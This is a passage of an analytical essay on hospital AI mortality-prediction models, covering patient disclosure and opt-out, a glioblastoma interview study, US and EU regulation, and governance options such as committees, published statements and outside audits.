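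Shielding the research from publicity favors the designers and the hospital. Patients benefit only if this leads to better research, and in the meantime they may not learn that they are part of an experiment. The team could have protected the study in a way that was better for patients by publishing its plan and end date, telling patients about the model and withholding only the results.

These priorities don't settle whether designers owe patients a duty. The designers also chose the priorities themselves, so they were deciding disputes to which they were a party. They deserve credit for looking for disagreement at all, and the clarification restricts what they can claim for their model. But an interview only lets patients object, without giving them any power over what happens next.

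### Whether patients should know, and may refuse

Patients can't object to a model they have never heard of. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) quotes Benjamin Collins, a physician at Vanderbilt, who says that surgery or research might require informed consent for AI. In other settings, clinicians don't need consent to use a tool approved by the Food and Drug Administration, though state laws may add duties. Some clinicians try to tell patients anyway. Collins says these conversations are difficult because clinicians can't answer every question about the AI.

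Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer with a median survival of 9 to 16 months. In 2025 researchers in St. Louis interviewed 13 people with the disease, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a model that predicts survival and quality of life. Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* that all 13 patients saw some benefit in the model and 12 had at least one concern.

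| Concern about predicting prognosis | Patients (of 13) | Caregivers (of 14) | Neurosurgeons (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients may lose hope | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| The output may be inaccurate or not apply | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Surgeons may rely on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The model is still experimental | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The surgeons had less time to mention each concern because their interviews were half as long. The last row is also weaker evidence of a difference than it appears, because the researchers asked only patients and caregivers how they would feel if the model were well established. Still, patients and caregivers raised the loss of hope far more often than the surgeons did.

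One caregiver was most afraid that doctors might base a prognosis or treatment plan on the model without telling the family. If the model turned out to be wrong, the caregiver said, "I don't trust the physicians anymore". This is a practical reason for disclosure, because a family that learns about the model only after a mistake may doubt everything else the doctor has told them.

Individual patients and caregivers wanted different things from the forecast. A caregiver said the family would probably have refused surgery if they had known how little time it would add. A patient worried that others would trust the number too much and give up on treatment that could help them. Another patient liked the idea of a machine because it wouldn't soften the truth to spare her feelings. Another participant said that only God knows how many days a person has. Every patient and caregiver in the study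 was White, and many came through the medical center that was developing the model. The study may have missed people who mistrust hospitals, who might have felt more strongly about disclosure.

The way palliative care providers describe these models also supports telling patients. Kathryn Huber, Matthew DeCamp and colleagues interviewed 45 providers at four academic medical centers and found that they generally saw AI prognosis as a form of "screening" for the end of life. According to Kusterbeck, the researchers drew four principles from these interviews: use of the tools should rest on evidence, take account of opportunity cost, distribute costs and benefits fairly, and respect people and their dignity.

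A woman invited for a screening mammogram knows what the test looks for, can decline it and expects to hear the result. Stanford's model rescores every admitted patient each day without such an invitation. But explaining the model to people who don't care about it takes time that staff could spend asking patients what they want.

Most patients flagged at Stanford die within a year, so telling a patient about the flag effectively gives them a prognosis, which some patients don't want. A hospital could avoid this by telling all patients about the model at admission, before it flags anyone. The notice could explain that a program estimates patients' risk of dying to help staff decide whom to ask about future care, and that patients may ask for their result, ask not to hear it, or ask staff to leave them out.

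A patient can refuse a conversation simply by saying no when a clinician raises it. Leaving a patient out of the scoring takes some technical work, but a hospital should be able to hide the flag for anyone who asks. Patients who opt out might miss a conversation they would have valued, so staff should still ask about their wishes in the ordinary way. Hospitals would have better grounds for refusing to let patients opt out of a deterioration alert, because a patient could die if staff missed a sudden crisis.

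Some patients may be willing to let a doctor use the score but not to let anyone else see it, a preference that a single yes-or-no consent form wouldn't record. One glioblastoma patient trusted the researchers with personal data but worried that companies might one day use it to set health insurance rates.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The FDA regulates a mortality model only if the software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress in 2016 exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, and that the FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision keeps many existing policies. According to the National Law Review, software is probably exempt if it uses ordinary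 clinical information, offers options instead of commands and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate.

Whether a model is regulated as a device also depends on how far ahead it predicts. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) notes that calculators of long-term risk can fall outside device rules, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA still treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device. A model that predicts death within a year therefore seems more likely to be exempt than one that predicts a crisis within a day. The status of Stanford's model is still unclear, because it reduces thousands of inputs to a yes-or-no flag, which gives a doctor little reasoning to evaluate.

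FDA review may not reveal whose goals a model serves. Of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on patient-centered outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). The agency plans to finalize its guidance on AI devices over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

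Federal transparency rules will soon weaken. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built and paid for it, its intended use, its known risks and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers must also apply risk management to such tools. In October 2026 ONC, the federal health information technology office, finalized the HTI-5 rule, which will remove both requirements on December 28.

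ONC proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria but cut only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but ONC still removed the AI requirements. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the information these requirements covered, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors treating patients.

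The old requirement had gaps too. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes it as covering tools supplied as part of certified software, so it would have applied more readily to Epic's index than to a model a hospital built. A developer's statement of intended use also couldn't show what threshold a hospital later chose, or whether its staff responded with a conversation or a hospice referral.

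The main remaining protection for exempt tools is the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Mortality models almost always use age. The rule could help if a hospital's flags led to less treatment for disabled patients than for others. It offers much less protection if the hospital steers all groups of patients equally toward cheaper care.

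The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives more weight to a system's purpose. Software is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, or if its use is on a list that includes emergency triage. Developers of high-risk systems must state the intended purpose, manage risks and make human oversight possible. Hospitals must tell people when a system on the list helps make decisions about them, but this duty doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A hospital might therefore have to tell patients about an emergency triage tool but not about a one-year mortality flag. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

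### Ways to settle the choice

These rules leave most of the decision to hospitals. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (October 2026) considered what health systems should predict, whom they should target and what they should do next, but its organizers did not intend to make formal recommendations.

A committee inside the hospital knows how its wards work and can stop a program that isn't helping. As the federal requirement disappears, the committee can replace it by writing the same 31 facts into the purchase contract. About three quarters of hospitals already divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI among several groups, according to Mokhtari-Dizaji.

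But many hospitals do little to check their models. Mokhtari-Dizaji cites a survey of 2,425 US hospitals in which 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, though neither check shows whose goals a model serves.

Ethics committee members work for the institution whose goals they are supposed to question, and they may not hear about disagreements. When Collins and colleagues looked for ethics consultations involving AI, they found no documented cases. Patients who don't know about a model are unlikely to request an ethics consultation about it.

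Giving patient representatives a vote would bring in concerns that staff may overlook, such as the loss of hope that only one of the 15 neurosurgeons mentioned. On a committee of nine, though, one patient's vote decides the result only when the other eight members split evenly. If those members voted at random, with either choice equally likely, that would happen 27% of the time. Two patients voting together would decide the result 55% of the time. Colleagues who share a budget will probably agree more often than random voting implies, so both figures are probably too high. A hospital could instead give the representatives a veto over a few decisions, such as raising the threshold or using the score for a new purpose.

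Representatives who can speak for the sickest patients are also hard to find. Several people Parsons and colleagues invited to a one-hour interview were too ill or too busy to take part, and serving on a committee takes much more time. A single representative cannot speak both for patients who want comfort and for those who want every treatment.

A published statement would cost less than either kind of committee. It could state the program's purpose, the threshold for a flag, who sees the flag, what action follows and how success is measured. Outsiders could then notice if the hospital raised the threshold soon after signing a new insurance contract. DeCamp and colleagues have argued that matching care to patients' priorities should be an explicit aim of mortality prediction, according to CU Anschutz's *Ethical Considerations In The Use Of AI Mortality Predictions* (2020). *The PALLI-AI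 Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI tools in palliative care, covers other points the statement could include: whether death is an acceptable proxy for palliative need, who acts on an alert and who answers for a false positive.

The hospital writes the statement itself, so it can name patients' goals as the model's purpose whatever threshold it uses. Most patients will never read the statement. It is more useful if it also commits the hospital to publishing a result that could embarrass it, such as how often patients who asked for more treatment received it.

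A hospital could turn the Stanford team's clarification into a prohibition on secondary use. It could bar staff from using the score to allocate beds, improve ratings or negotiate with insurers, and log who opens it. *Advancing Tumor Treatment Through Artificial Intelligence and Mathematical Modeling*, a 2026 review, warns that insurers may use risk calculators to decide who is eligible for treatment or to penalize doctors whose decisions fall outside set thresholds. Patients might accept scoring more readily if they knew their scores couldn't be used in these ways.

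Such limits are hard to enforce. A log can record that a doctor saw the flag but not whether it influenced a decision about surgery. An insurer barred from seeing a hospital's score could build its own from claims data. Limits therefore work best when few people receive the score, which conflicts with Stanford's reasons for showing it to the whole team.

An outside audit can find things that nobody inside the hospital wants to look for, and even a simple comparison can reveal a lot. In the Texas part of Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatment in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised that to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The companies running the software receive part of the savings from denials, so whether its errors are wrongful denials or wrongful approvals matters as much as how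 many it makes.

Medicare had also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months, but the public learned of this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. An audit that the hospital can keep secret may change little. Lu and colleagues published their audit of the reliability and fairness of Stanford's advance care planning models, but they worked at Stanford themselves.

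Outside auditors would need access to patients' records and freedom to publish their findings, and hospitals have reasons to resist both. Even with both, auditors could judge whether care matched patients' goals only if the hospital had recorded those goals before clinicians saw the model's flag.
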